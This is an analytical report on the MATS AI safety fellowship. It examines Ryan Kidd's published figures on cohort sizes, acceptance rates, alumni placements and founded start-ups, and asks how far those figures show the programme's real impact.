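# Ryan Kidd's statistics on the careers of MATS alumni

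## What is MATS, and what do its cohort sizes and acceptance rates show?

MATS is a research fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months, usually in Berkeley or London, and covers the fellow's living costs. Ryan Kidd has helped run MATS since 2022. He has published figures on the discussion site LessWrong about how many people go through the programme, where they work afterwards and what organisations they start. About 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. These are the two best-known figures, and they also appear in MATS's call for Summer 2026 applications.

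The 80% figure depends on a distinction between safety work and capabilities work. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful. Safety work tries to make them behave as people intend, or to limit the damage when they don't. The same company often does both, and the line between them isn't always clear even to the people doing the work. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* on LessWrong, Kidd says that some alumni on the safety teams of large AI companies ticked the boxes for both safety and capabilities in a MATS survey.

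### How the fellowship works

The programme began in late 2021 as SERI MATS. SERI stood for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. Older documents refer to participants as "scholars".

A fellow joins a stream, which is a mentor or small team of mentors with a research agenda, and spends the main programme on a project within it. Most streams do experiments on machine-learning models, while others work on governance, theory or security. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the main programme lasts 12 weeks and comes with a stipend of $1,250 a week, housing, meals, an office, a computing budget and a research manager who helps plan the project and clear obstacles. The length and stipend vary by cohort. MATS cut the programme to ten weeks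 for its first autumn cohort, which ran from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of a shift from two cohorts a year to three. It has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for Winter 2027.

Fellows can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, with further funding and mentorship. Kidd said 75% of the Summer 2025 cohort received one, and MATS now puts the share of fellows at over 80%. A typical fellow therefore spends longer in the extension than in the main programme, and someone who has "finished MATS" may still be funded by MATS.

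### Kidd's position and his shortform

Kidd said on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety* that he was one of five participants in the MATS pilot, a part-time online reading group followed by a two-month research project. He gave the organisers some recommendations, and they invited him to help run the next round. Soon they had left and he was running it with Christian Smith. His EA Forum profile lists him as co-executive director from 2022 to 2026 and as chief executive since.

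He is therefore reporting on his own organisation, and the numbers also help it attract applicants. Funders have reason to care about them too. Kidd told Haimes that the large funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave MATS more money as it came to trust how MATS chose mentors. He also has a second interest in the count of founders, because he sits on the board of Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organisations, and advises another, Halcyon Futures. Kidd (2025) declared an "obvious" conflict of interest at the top of his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*.

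A shortform, which LessWrong also calls quick takes, is a page where one user posts brief notes as comments and others reply. The notes don't need a title, methods section or data. Kidd opened his in October 2022, and it is more of a notebook than a series of outcome reports. His notes from April 2023 to April 2024 deal with the programme's goals and the types of organisation in the field. His LessWrong comments up to March 2025 include a comparison of hourly stipends across AI safety fellowships (average $26), a list of questions that people who run such programmes should ask themselves, and a rough estimate of how fast the field should grow, based on an analogy with the Apollo programme. Kidd (2025) also posted salary data for AI safety nonprofits on the EA Forum, in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, and remarked that applications to MATS were growing by 70% a year.

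### Cohort sizes and running totals

Kidd gave the sizes of the first three cohorts after the pilot in a LessWrong comment in November 2023, and the size of the Summer 2024 cohort in later comments. The Summer 2025 figure is only an approximation, based on his remark in the discussion under his essay on founders that SPAR, a remote and mostly part-time mentoring programme, had taken about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. The Summer 2026 figure comes from a page on MATS's website that Longterm Wiki preserved.

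| Cohort | Fellows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | 5 | Kidd, to Haimes |
| Summer 2022 | 30 | Kidd's comment of November 2023 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | Kidd's comment of November 2023 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | Kidd's comment of November 2023 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | MATS's own count |
| Summer 2024 | 90 | Kidd |
| Summer 2025 | about 100 | *AI safety undervalues founders*, discussion |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | Longterm Wiki, copy of MATS's page |

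The summer cohort has grown fourfold in four years. The number of mentors has also grown, to about 100 for the 120 fellows in Summer 2026.

In the abstract of an April 2024 talk, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Kidd put the total at 213 scholars over five programmes, but the first five rows of the table add up to 216. The most likely reason for the gap is that some people attended twice and his total counts them once. Thomas Larsen, for instance, whose testimonial is on the MATS site, took part in both Summer 2022 and the following winter.

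The call for Summer 2026 applications gave a total of 446 fellows. Some announcements say "450+", which is either a slightly later count or 446 rounded up. Subtracting the earlier 213 fellows and the 90 from Summer 2024 leaves 143 for the next two cohorts. If about 100 of them were in Summer 2025, Winter 2024–25 had only about 40, less than half the size of the cohort before it. It may really have been that small, but the estimate would also be too low if some fellows returned for a second cohort or if Summer 2025 had fewer than 100.

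The newest total, from a MATS page that features an August 2026 paper, is 631 "researchers" who have participated since late 2021. That is 185 more than the earlier figure of 446. The Summer 2026 cohort accounts for 120 of the increase, and the Winter 2026 cohort presumably for most of the rest.

These totals aren't counts of alumni. When Kidd appeared on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in January 2026 (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*), the host introduced the 446 as alumni, but three-quarters of the Summer 2025 cohort had gone on to a six-month extension, and many of them would still have been in it. The 631 include people who arrived in 2026 and have had little or no time to find a job. MATS therefore limits the headline figure on its front page, currently 75% of alumni in the field, to "pre-2026 alumni". That group is much closer to 446 people than to 631, so multiplying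 631 by 75% overstates the number of alumni in the field.

### Acceptance rates

In November 2025, in the discussion under his essay on founders, Kidd said that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. The 4.3% is a share of everyone who submitted the first stage of the application. Among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. For Winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. The acceptance rate for mentors also fell, from 100% for Summer 2022 to 27% for Winter 2026.

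The acceptance rate fell because the number of applicants grew about 25-fold while the number of places roughly tripled. In 2022, MATS had 30 fellows and an acceptance rate of 33%, which implies about 90 applicants. In 2025, it had 100 fellows and a rate of 4.3%, which implies about 2,300.

The trend seems to have stopped after Summer 2025. In an analysis of the Summer 2026 selection, MATS counts about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers, or 5.5%. That rate is slightly higher than the year before, and the number of applicants is about the same, even though Kidd was reporting growth of 70 to 80% a year in late 2025. MATS may have defined an applicant differently in the two summers, and the 2,300 for Summer 2025 is approximate because it is based on "about 100".

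The 2026 acceptance rate depends heavily on which applicants are counted. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum, and a second round of automated scoring cut the field to about 600. Only those 600 applied to particular mentors, and 20% of them were accepted.

A low acceptance rate shows that MATS can choose among many applicants, some of whom would have done well without it. That matters a good deal for how much credit the programme deserves for its alumni's success. The rate is much weaker evidence of whether the 2025 fellows were better than the 2022 fellows, a question on which Kidd met sharp disagreement.

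### Have the fellows improved?

The argument started from a side point in *AI safety undervalues founders*, where Kidd dismissed the worry that rapid growth would dilute the field, saying that programmes like MATS could simply enforce high standards. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, replied that they could not. He argued that a growing field attracts people who want its money and status, and that they learn to look like whatever the selectors are looking for, which makes every signal of talent noisier. Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme for four years.

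Habryka was astonished. He thought it was "very very obvious" that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that at the end of the programme, half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. They might be better machine-learning researchers than their predecessors, but he thought they were worse contributors to the field.

Kidd then gave the acceptance rates. He also said that three measures had consistently gone up: mentors' ratings of their fellows, placements after the programme, and scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test. He had no plots ready. Based on his own experience of the fellows, he rejected the claim about half of them, but he agreed that the average fellow now spends far more time on experiments than on reading about AI strategy, which he considers a good thing.

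Habryka has the stronger argument about the acceptance rate. His theory is that more and more people are trying to game the selection, and a falling rate is what we would expect if he were right. Only a rising rate would have counted against his theory. When another commenter made a similar point, Kidd said he had not meant the rates as counter-evidence in their own right.

The coding scores don't settle much either. MATS began using the test only in Winter 2023–24, so there are no scores for the early cohorts that Habryka remembers fondly. Kidd had also written earlier that many applicants get the maximum score, and the test can't distinguish the very good from the merely good among them. And Habryka doesn't much care about additional machine-learning skill anyway.

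Habryka found the mentors' ratings the most interesting of the three. He guessed that they had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who want little besides machine-learning skill, and had become good at finding it for them. Kidd called this "basically correct" and said he saw it as a feature. The average rating can therefore rise without the fellows getting any better by the earlier mentors' standards. Habryka wondered whether MATS had the ratings broken down by individual mentor. Such a breakdown would test whether fellows had improved by the same mentors' standards, because some mentors have returned repeatedly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, supervised fellows in each of the first three cohorts after the pilot. Kidd's reply did not include a breakdown.

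The selection process for Summer 2026, which MATS designed after this exchange, leans in the direction Habryka described. The composite score for the experimental track is 50% research skills, 35% technical execution (half of which is machine-learning engineering) and 15% soft skills. Understanding of the risks from AI is not a separate category, though applicants must describe their motivation at the first stage.

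Habryka's evidence is thin, consisting of his impressions from talking to fellows. He later narrowed the claim, saying he had been thinking of the people he would want to hire at Lightcone. A MATS mentor in the same discussion doubted that caring about existential risk was the right test for technical researchers. He preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, but he had not seen many of them at the latest poster session, where most projects struck him as shallow.

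One participant who attended both MATS 4.0, in Summer 2023, and MATS 8.0, in Summer 2025, guessed that quality had gone down slightly. They recalled that a few people in the earlier cohort were more impressive than almost anyone in the later one, but that the earlier cohort also had more people who were "very incompetent". Some fellows in 2025 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's memory, but it fits what is known about the selection, because heavier screening on measurable skills would remove the weakest candidates without helping to find the most original ones. If so, Kidd could be right about the admissions bar, and Habryka could also be right about the kind of people he thinks are missing.

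Another commenter offered a simpler explanation that doesn't involve gaming. The first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had been waiting for something like MATS. Most of them applied early, so each later and larger cohort has had to recruit from people who became interested more recently.

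## Where did Kidd say alumni went, and what did they found?

The 80% and 10% figures at first described only older alumni. Kidd wrote about alumni careers in a 2025 shortform comment, but the figures discussed here come from MATS's own announcements. The earliest, a call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS 9.0, due by October 2, 2025, claimed that 80% of alumni who "graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded "active" start-ups in the field.

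Kidd said the 80% included "200+" people at organisations including the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the British government's UK AI Security Institute, and the American think tank RAND. The "200+" also included people at Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, smaller organisations that specialise in AI safety research and in testing models for dangerous behaviour.

The call doesn't explain how MATS got these figures. They may come from a count that Kidd promised after the 2024 alumni survey. He said then that the survey was an incomplete record of where alumni worked, and that MATS was looking up each person separately, since the information was usually public.

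### From percentages to people

About 303 people had finished the main programme by the end of 2024, counting the 213 in Kidd's earlier total and the 90 fellows from Summer 2024. The 80% working on AI safety would therefore be about 242 people, and the 10% who founded start-ups about 30. The founders are presumably among the 242, since running an AI safety start-up counts as working on AI safety, so the two percentages shouldn't be added together.

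That leaves about 60 alumni outside the field, and the call doesn't mention them. Some may be doing capabilities work. The only published figure for the share of alumni doing so comes from the 2024 survey, and Kidd corrected it from 7% to 1%. The original figure wrongly included two people who had not finished the programme early enough to be covered. Two others were in the right cohorts but answered late. Counting them would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but Kidd thought this would mislead in the other direction, because other late answers were also missing. None of these figures can be applied to the 60, since people who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in a survey about it.

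The "200+" figure is harder to make sense of. If 200 of the 242 had jobs at organisations like the eight named, only about 40 were left for independent research, doctorates and everything else. But *MATS alumni impact analysis* reported that 49% of respondents to the 2024 survey had jobs in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Among 303 people, those shares would be about 150 with jobs and 90 working independently, so "200+" is some 50 more people in jobs than the survey implies.

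Some of them could have found jobs in the intervening year. People often do independent research on a grant while they look for something longer-term, and the *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* describes one group of fellows at that stage. In December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 17% had not found employment and only 6% (probably one person) worked at a technical safety organisation. Most had wanted to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), but the retrospective found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did.

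More than half of the independent researchers would have had to move into jobs to close the gap, which is a lot for one year. The words "and more" probably explain part of it. In 2026, the MATS home page listed employers and then academic research groups at Berkeley, New York University, MIT and elsewhere. If doctoral students in such groups count towards the "200+", the figure is much easier to believe, but it then covers alumni attached to any institution, not just employees of AI companies and well-known safety organisations.

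### Which employers?

The call also doesn't break down the "200+" by employer, so Anthropic could have five of them or a hundred. People in the field disagree about whether a safety job at a frontier company is a good outcome. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Habryka complained that growth in the field was mostly "shoveling talent" into the labs, where people came under pressure to understate the risks. Kidd disagreed. He said Anthropic's safety work had some value and he would like more people to do it, along with more people at nonprofits and in advocacy. Someone who shares Habryka's view would want to subtract part of the 80% but can't tell how much.

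A later MATS analysis does have a breakdown, based on a survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but it doesn't look usable. Its table groups 106 respondents by their latest cohort. Adding up the rows gives about 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier labs. The 81% includes all 18 respondents from the extension phase after Summer 2025, who had only just begun it. On the same page, MATS writes that 50% to 80% or more of respondents, depending on the cohort, work at a safety nonprofit or company, which doesn't match the table. Something probably went wrong when MATS turned the survey answers into yes-or-no categories.

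Besides the companies and research organisations, the home page lists Meta AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (one of the oldest AI safety organisations) and MATS's funder, Coefficient Giving, as employers of alumni. It gives no numbers for any of them.

### How the claim grew

In its call for Summer 2026, MATS kept both percentages but dropped the words "graduated before 2025" and "active", so it presented the 80% as a share of "alumni".

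Without the cut-off date, the claim covers many more people. If it includes all 446 fellows, the 80% is 357 people, about 115 more than the earlier claim implied. Those extra people would have to come from the 143 fellows who took part in 2025. But according to the MATS 9.0 call, 75 of those 143 were going on to the extension. MATS could truthfully include them in the 80% because they were doing AI safety research, but they were doing it as MATS fellows, so counting them doesn't show where people go after MATS.

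The 10% figure for founders is even less plausible for the larger group of 446, because it would mean 45 founders. The number of founders would have had to rise by half in a few months, mainly through people who had just finished the programme or were still in it.

The simplest explanation is that someone shortened the sentence. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, advertised the same Summer 2026 round on a mailing list for language researchers and kept both "graduated before 2025" and "active". He also credited MATS papers with more than 7,800 citations, compared with 7,400 in the public call, so he probably sent his message later. MATS was still using the narrower claim, and the broader one doesn't seem to be based on a new count.

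Kidd then made a stronger claim in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, which Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* dates to January 4, 2026. Asked how many fellows become professional employees in the field, Kidd said that 80% of the 446 had "gone on to get permanent jobs in AI safety" and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. The Future of Life Institute's *Can AI Do Our Alignment Homework?* is a cross-post of this interview, so it doesn't count as a second statement.

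If MATS's other numbers are right, 80% of all 446 alumni can't have had permanent jobs in AI safety. Of the 143 fellows from 2025, 75 had gone into an extension that would still have been running in early January, which leaves 68. Even if all 68 and all 242 older alumni in the field had permanent jobs, the total would be 310, or about 70% of 446. To reach 80%, around 95% of the older alumni would need permanent jobs in AI safety, but MATS still put their share in the field at 80%.

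Kidd corrected himself almost immediately, adding that some of the 80% were independent researchers with grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund, which he thought was "a fine situation". However, a grant for six months or a year isn't a permanent job. He seems to have meant that 80% were working on AI safety in some way, which is the claim in the written announcements.

The 2026 home page repeated the 80% figure, again for "alumni" without a cut-off, alongside a total of 527 researchers. The current figure is 75% of pre-2026 alumni, or about 335 people if that group is roughly the 446. The drop from 80% could mean the 2025 cohorts have done less well so far. If the older alumni are still at 80%, the share among the 2025 fellows is about 65%. But some older alumni may also have left the field, and a single percentage for everyone can't distinguish between these explanations.

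### The organisations

In November 2023, MATS credited its alumni with founding five organisations. The lists in the later calls for applications omit two of them, Cadenza Labs and the Center for AI Policy, and add four others. Several of the nine work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

| Organisation | What it does | Lists that name it | Sign of recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
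| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for deception | 2023, MATS 9.0, Summer 2026 | Founder still its chief executive in 2026 |
| Timaeus | Studies how models develop during training | 2023, MATS 9.0, Summer 2026 | Founder still its executive director in 2026 |
| Leap Labs | Began in interpretability | 2023, MATS 9.0, Summer 2026 | Described as active in autumn 2025 |
| Cadenza Labs | Interpretability research | 2023 | None on the later lists |
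| Center for AI Policy | Advocacy for AI safety policy | 2023 | None on the later lists; founder has left |
| Atla AI | Tools for evaluating AI models | MATS 9.0 | Described as active in autumn 2025 |
| Theorem | Software verification | MATS 9.0, Summer 2026 | Described as active in autumn 2025 |
| Workshop Labs | Personalised AI models | MATS 9.0, Summer 2026 | Described as active in autumn 2025 |
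| Simplex | Interpretability based on mathematical theory | Summer 2026 | Leaders named as MATS mentors in January 2026 |

Absence from a list doesn't show that an organisation has closed, because both of the later lists end with "and more". Atla AI was on the autumn 2025 list but not the next call's. It may have closed, or it may have been left out for another reason, for example to make room for Simplex. Being on the Summer 2026 list is also weaker evidence that a start-up was active than being on the earlier one, because the Summer 2026 call no longer said the start-ups were active.

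The start-ups Kidd described include both companies and nonprofits. He told Haimes that Theorem and Atla AI had gone through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley accelerator for new companies, and described Apollo and Timaeus as nonprofits. A company like Theorem can raise venture capital if investors expect a profit, while a nonprofit has to persuade a small number of funders. Kidd said nonprofits typically start with three to six months of funding.

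The lists leave out some organisations that alumni started. One fellow from the Spring 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, whose testimonial is on the 2026 home page, co-founded PRISM Eval after MATS and built a system there that automatically searches for ways to make models misbehave. He has since started another venture, WeaveMind.

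### Why 10% is not a number of organisations

The 10% is a share of alumni, so it counts founders rather than organisations. If three alumni start an organisation together, they add three people to the 10% but only one name to the list. Feuillade-Montixi founded two organisations, so he adds one person to the 10% and two names to the list. Co-founders who never attended MATS don't affect the percentage, though their organisation can still appear on the list.

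About 30 founders could therefore have started 30 organisations or only a dozen. The nine in the table, together with Decode Research, PRISM Eval and WeaveMind, make 12. These would account for nearly everyone in the 10% if each had two or three MATS alumni among its founders, but if most had only one, there must be many other organisations that MATS hasn't named. Readers can't tell which is true unless MATS publishes a full list of the organisations and the alumni who founded each.

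Because of the word "active", the 10% excludes founders whose organisations have all closed, so it is a poor measure of how often alumni try to start something. Suppose that 40 alumni had founded organisations and ten of them no longer had one running. MATS would report 10%, although 13% had become founders. Someone deciding whether to fund the next group of founders would want to know about those ten.

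In its plain meaning, "active" also describes the organisation, not the founder's role in it. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy but now works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop. Whether he counts towards the 10% would depend on whether the Center was still running. The figure isn't weighted by the organisation's size, so a co-founder of Apollo Research counts the same as the founder of a month-old company with no employees.

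## How accurate are the counts?

MATS has counted its alumni's jobs through the 2024 survey and by searching for each person individually, a method Kidd described later. The 80% figure probably comes from the individual searches.

A survey misses people who don't reply, but it can collect details that a public profile leaves out. One respondent in 2024 was a postdoc working on topics unrelated to alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend) but still thought about it in their spare time, which LinkedIn doesn't show.

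Looking people up can in principle cover everyone, since MATS knows who took part, but it is hard to tell from a job title at an AI company whether someone works on safety. Another respondent was about to join a safety team at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", and someone there whose job is to make models more powerful can have the same title. Profiles also go out of date. A person whose grant has run out may keep calling themselves an independent researcher for months.

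The two methods also differ in who decides what counts as safety work. Alumni chose their own category in the survey, but MATS staff have to choose for them when looking people up, and MATS benefits from a high count of alumni in safety work.

### The 2024 survey

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, from the pilot to Summer 2023. By mid-2024, 72 of them (46%) had answered. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (ways of keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%, or 56 people. One person (1.4%) worked on capabilities, and the other 15 or so were doing something else.

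If the 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni, which is close to the 153 that Kidd's cohort sizes add up to. We don't know from the survey what the 85 who didn't answer were doing, so the true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157, if none of the 85 were) to 90% (141 of 157, if all of them were).

The range shows how much depends on the missing answers, though neither extreme is plausible. The true share could reach 80% only if at least 70 of the 85 people who didn't answer were in alignment. That would be 82% of them, slightly more than among those who did answer. This could happen if alumni with demanding new jobs ignored the questionnaire while those between positions had time to answer. It seems more likely that people who had left the field were less inclined to respond. If between half and three-quarters of the 85 were in alignment,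 the true share was between 63% and 76%.

The 78% also includes people whose position was insecure. Among all respondents, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years" and had found short-term grants too stressful.

Missing data should affect a figure much less if it comes from looking people up. Suppose MATS failed to find a tenth of its alumni and left them out of the calculation. If 80% of the rest were in safety, the true share would be between 72% and 82%. So the later 80% could be much better evidence than the survey's 78%. How much better depends on how many people MATS couldn't find and how it classified doubtful jobs, neither of which it gave in its announcements.

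### How many went into capabilities work?

The survey's figure for capabilities work is very fragile because, after being corrected from 7% to 1.4%, it represents only one person. Two others from the relevant cohorts also chose capabilities, but they first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics.

MATS published how these three people described their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, so almost anyone would call this capabilities work. The second worked on "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic. The third worked on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would call safety work. Depending on who classifies them, either one or all three could count as working on capabilities.

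Kidd was right that adding these two, but not the several other alumni who also answered late, would have inflated the share. But at least two people in the late group, which sounds small, worked on capabilities or said they did, compared with one of the 72 who answered on time. People who answer a survey late often resemble those who never answer more closely than prompt respondents do, so the survey probably missed some capabilities workers.

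In 2026, a reader commenting on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, used the 2024 survey to argue that MATS had sent only three alumni into capabilities for every 100 in safety jobs. Another comment gave a much higher figure of one capabilities role for every eight safety roles, or 12.5 per 100, based on "longitudinal MATS career data", meaning data that follow the same people over time.

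Kidd almost certainly wrote that comment. It refers to "our alumni" and revises an estimate of how many additional capabilities researchers would cancel out the benefit of one additional safety researcher, raising it to around 100. Kidd (2023) had put the number at five to ten in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, the post the reader had just referred to.

If 80% of alumni are in safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 means that 10% are in capabilities. With 56 survey respondents in alignment, the same ratio would put seven in capabilities instead of one. However, Kidd's comment was about alumni "employed" in such roles, which may exclude independent researchers. Only 49% of the survey respondents had alignment jobs or internships, and an eighth of that is about 6%. The ratio therefore implies that roughly 6% to 10% of alumni are in capabilities, depending on what Kidd meant by "employed".

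That is more than Kidd expected in the programme's early days. In the 2023 post, MATS considered it "very unlikely" that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. If 6% to 10% of the about 303 people in the six cohorts up to the end of 2024 went into capabilities, that is 18 to 30 people, or an average of three to five per cohort.

Non-response could explain part of the gap between the survey and the later ratio. For it to explain the whole gap, even at the upper figure of 10%, about 16 of the 157 alumni would have had to be working on capabilities in 2024. Only one alum who answered on time was, so the other 15 would have been among the 85 who didn't. That would be 18% of the non-respondents, more than ten times the rate among respondents. Non-respondents probably were more likely to work on capabilities, but a difference that large is hard to believe.

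Time probably matters too. Some survey respondents had left MATS less than a year earlier, and many were living on grants. By 2026 most of them would have had to find more permanent work, and AI companies have many jobs. Someone on a company's safety team can also move to a capabilities team without changing employer. The newer data presumably also include later cohorts, which were larger and which MATS selected more heavily for the machine-learning skill those companies want.

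How alumni were classified could raise or lower the ratio. Some alumni on safety teams ticked both boxes in 2024, and if the newer data allow only one role per person, someone had to choose which role to count.

For alumni today, 8 to 1 is more believable than the survey's 56 to 1. It seems to rest on more complete data, and Kidd had no obvious motive to make the number look worse. A reader had just defended MATS with a more favourable number, which he could have let stand.

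### The Spring 2024 extension

The 36 fellows in the Spring 2024 extension came from the Winter 2023–24 cohort, so the alumni survey didn't cover them. MATS followed up about five months after the extension ended and heard from 18. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

Most of the difference between 61% and 80% comes from what the two figures measure. Of the 18 people in this group, 11 (61%) work full-time in AI safety and another four (22%) do some safety work, but not full-time. The group is therefore well below 80% if only full-time work counts, and slightly above it, at 83%, if any safety work does. MATS's claim that 80% work "directly" in AI safety doesn't specify a minimum number of hours.

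The retrospective's figure of 6% at technical safety organisations is doubtful. Elsewhere in it, MATS wrote that about 17% had found work at "established orgs", which would be three people. Adding them to the six independent researchers, four doctoral students, three people without a job, one founder and one person building skills in industry makes 18. The 6% figure would mean only one person worked at an organisation, leaving two unaccounted for. Perhaps MATS meant the 6% to cover only organisations that do technical safety research, and the other two worked somewhere else.

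At least one of the 15 people doing safety work must have been unemployed, unless the person in industry, whose job was outside AI safety, did some safety work on the side. Three people had no job and three did no safety work, so if the person in industry was one of the latter, at most two of the unemployed were. An unemployed person can do useful research, but a funder reading that 80% of alumni "work" in AI safety would probably assume that they are paid for it.

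Timing also helps reconcile the two figures. MATS made the 80% claim in autumn 2025, so these fellows had most of another year to find work. They are also just 36 of the 303 alumni. Even if only 61% of them had been in the field by then, replacing them with a group at 80% would raise the overall share by about two percentage points.

MATS acknowledged that the sample was small and that respondents might not be representative. It called the unemployment a "partial failure" of how it prepares people to leave. Fifty fellows had applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 36 based on mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether they had secured funding. The result is a little more worrying because we might expect those accepted to do better than the rest of their cohort. But some of those who didn't apply may have had a job waiting.

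### A count from outside MATS

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay analysed the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including 218 from MATS. He estimated that about 80% of alumni across all nine were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

Clay probably published the analysis in late 2025 or early 2026, based on careers as they stood a few months earlier. This estimate rests on two facts. He built the dataset during a summer project, almost certainly in 2025, and a reader compared his 218 people with 446, the total MATS was using around the start of 2026. MATS was using higher totals later that year.

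He used AI tools to extract the data and then judged for himself whether each person worked in AI safety. When readers were surprised by how high the share was, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He described the results as "directional". In the same reply he pointed out that MATS had found a very similar proportion among its alumni. Because he used MATS's figure to support his estimate, the estimate is hard to use as confirmation of that figure. He also didn't publish a separate share for the 218 people from MATS.

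Clay's sample is also incomplete, because he could include only alumni who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. He thought these were between a third and a half of all alumni. For MATS, they were 218 out of 446, or 49%. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader suggested that people who had left the field might drop MATS from their profiles because new employers wouldn't recognise it. Senior safety researchers might drop it too, to avoid messages from strangers. The reader thought the first effect was probably larger, which would make Clay's 80% too high.

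The profiles also include current participants, who are working on AI safety more or less by definition. Others went on to a further fellowship (11% of the whole sample and 7% of those from MATS). If Clay counted either group as working in the field, people who had not found a job in it raised his estimate.

The three counts with many missing people each have a range, calculated the same way as for the alumni survey. The lower end assumes that none of the missing people were in the field, and the upper end assumes that all of them were.

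| Count | People reached | Share in safety | Range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36–90% |
| Extension follow-up, December 2024 | 18 of 36 | 83%, including part-time work | 42–92% |
| Clay, nine fellowships | 647, perhaps a third to a half of alumni | about 80% | 27–93% |

Three counts all came out close to 80%, but they could easily be wrong in the same direction. All three depended on people who had chosen to stay in touch with MATS or to advertise a fellowship, and such people are more likely to have stayed in the field. More surveys of this kind would probably produce the same figure even if it were wrong. The best support for it would be MATS's own search for every alumnus, if that search was thorough.

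Clay's estimate for the AI companies is harder to compare with Kidd's. When asked how many fellows worked for frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. This figure doesn't measure capabilities work, because it could include a lab's policy or operations staff and leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

It is also an average over very different programmes. Several of the nine focus on governance, and Tarbell trains journalists, so their alumni are much less likely than MATS's to become engineers at an AI company. If all of the roughly 30 people had come from MATS, they would make up 13% of its 218 profiles. If they were spread evenly over the nine programmes, that share would be 4.5%. The 6% to 10% implied by Kidd's ratio falls between the two.

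## Do the figures show that MATS made a difference?

A placement rate describes where people are now, but how much credit MATS deserves for it depends on what would have happened without the program. If an alumnus would have got into AI safety anyway, MATS hasn't added anyone to the field. Even if MATS did bring them in, their employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good, in which case MATS has only changed who does the work.

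Suppose two programmes each train 100 people, and 80 from each later work in AI safety. Programme A recruits capable engineers who would mostly have stayed in other industries, and its fellows join organisations that struggle to fill vacancies. Programme B picks the most committed applicants in a crowded field.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows working in AI safety afterwards | 80 | 80 |
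| Fellows who would have got there anyway | 20 | 76 |
| People the programme brought into the field | 60 | 4 |
| Of these, people who took a job from an equally good candidate | 10 | 3 |
| Net gain to the field | 50 | 1 |

Both programmes could truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate. MATS accepts about one applicant in twenty, many of them already keen on AI safety, so it could be much closer to B than its placement rate suggests.

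### The 2026 audit

Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, looked for published evidence on these questions from 17 training programmes, including MATS. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. None of the programmes had published results for a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began.

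She counted MATS among the most transparent of the 17. She was most struck by the finding in its 2024 alumni survey that 30% of respondents would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people that motivated are the most likely to have ended up in alignment research without MATS. MATS might therefore be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect", meaning that the 80% could reflect whom MATS picks more than what it does for them.

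The 30% is weaker evidence than she suggests. The stipend was $4,800 a month in Summer 2023, and anyone willing to give that up presumably thought MATS offered something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. So their answer is a sign of how much they valued the programme as well as of their commitment.

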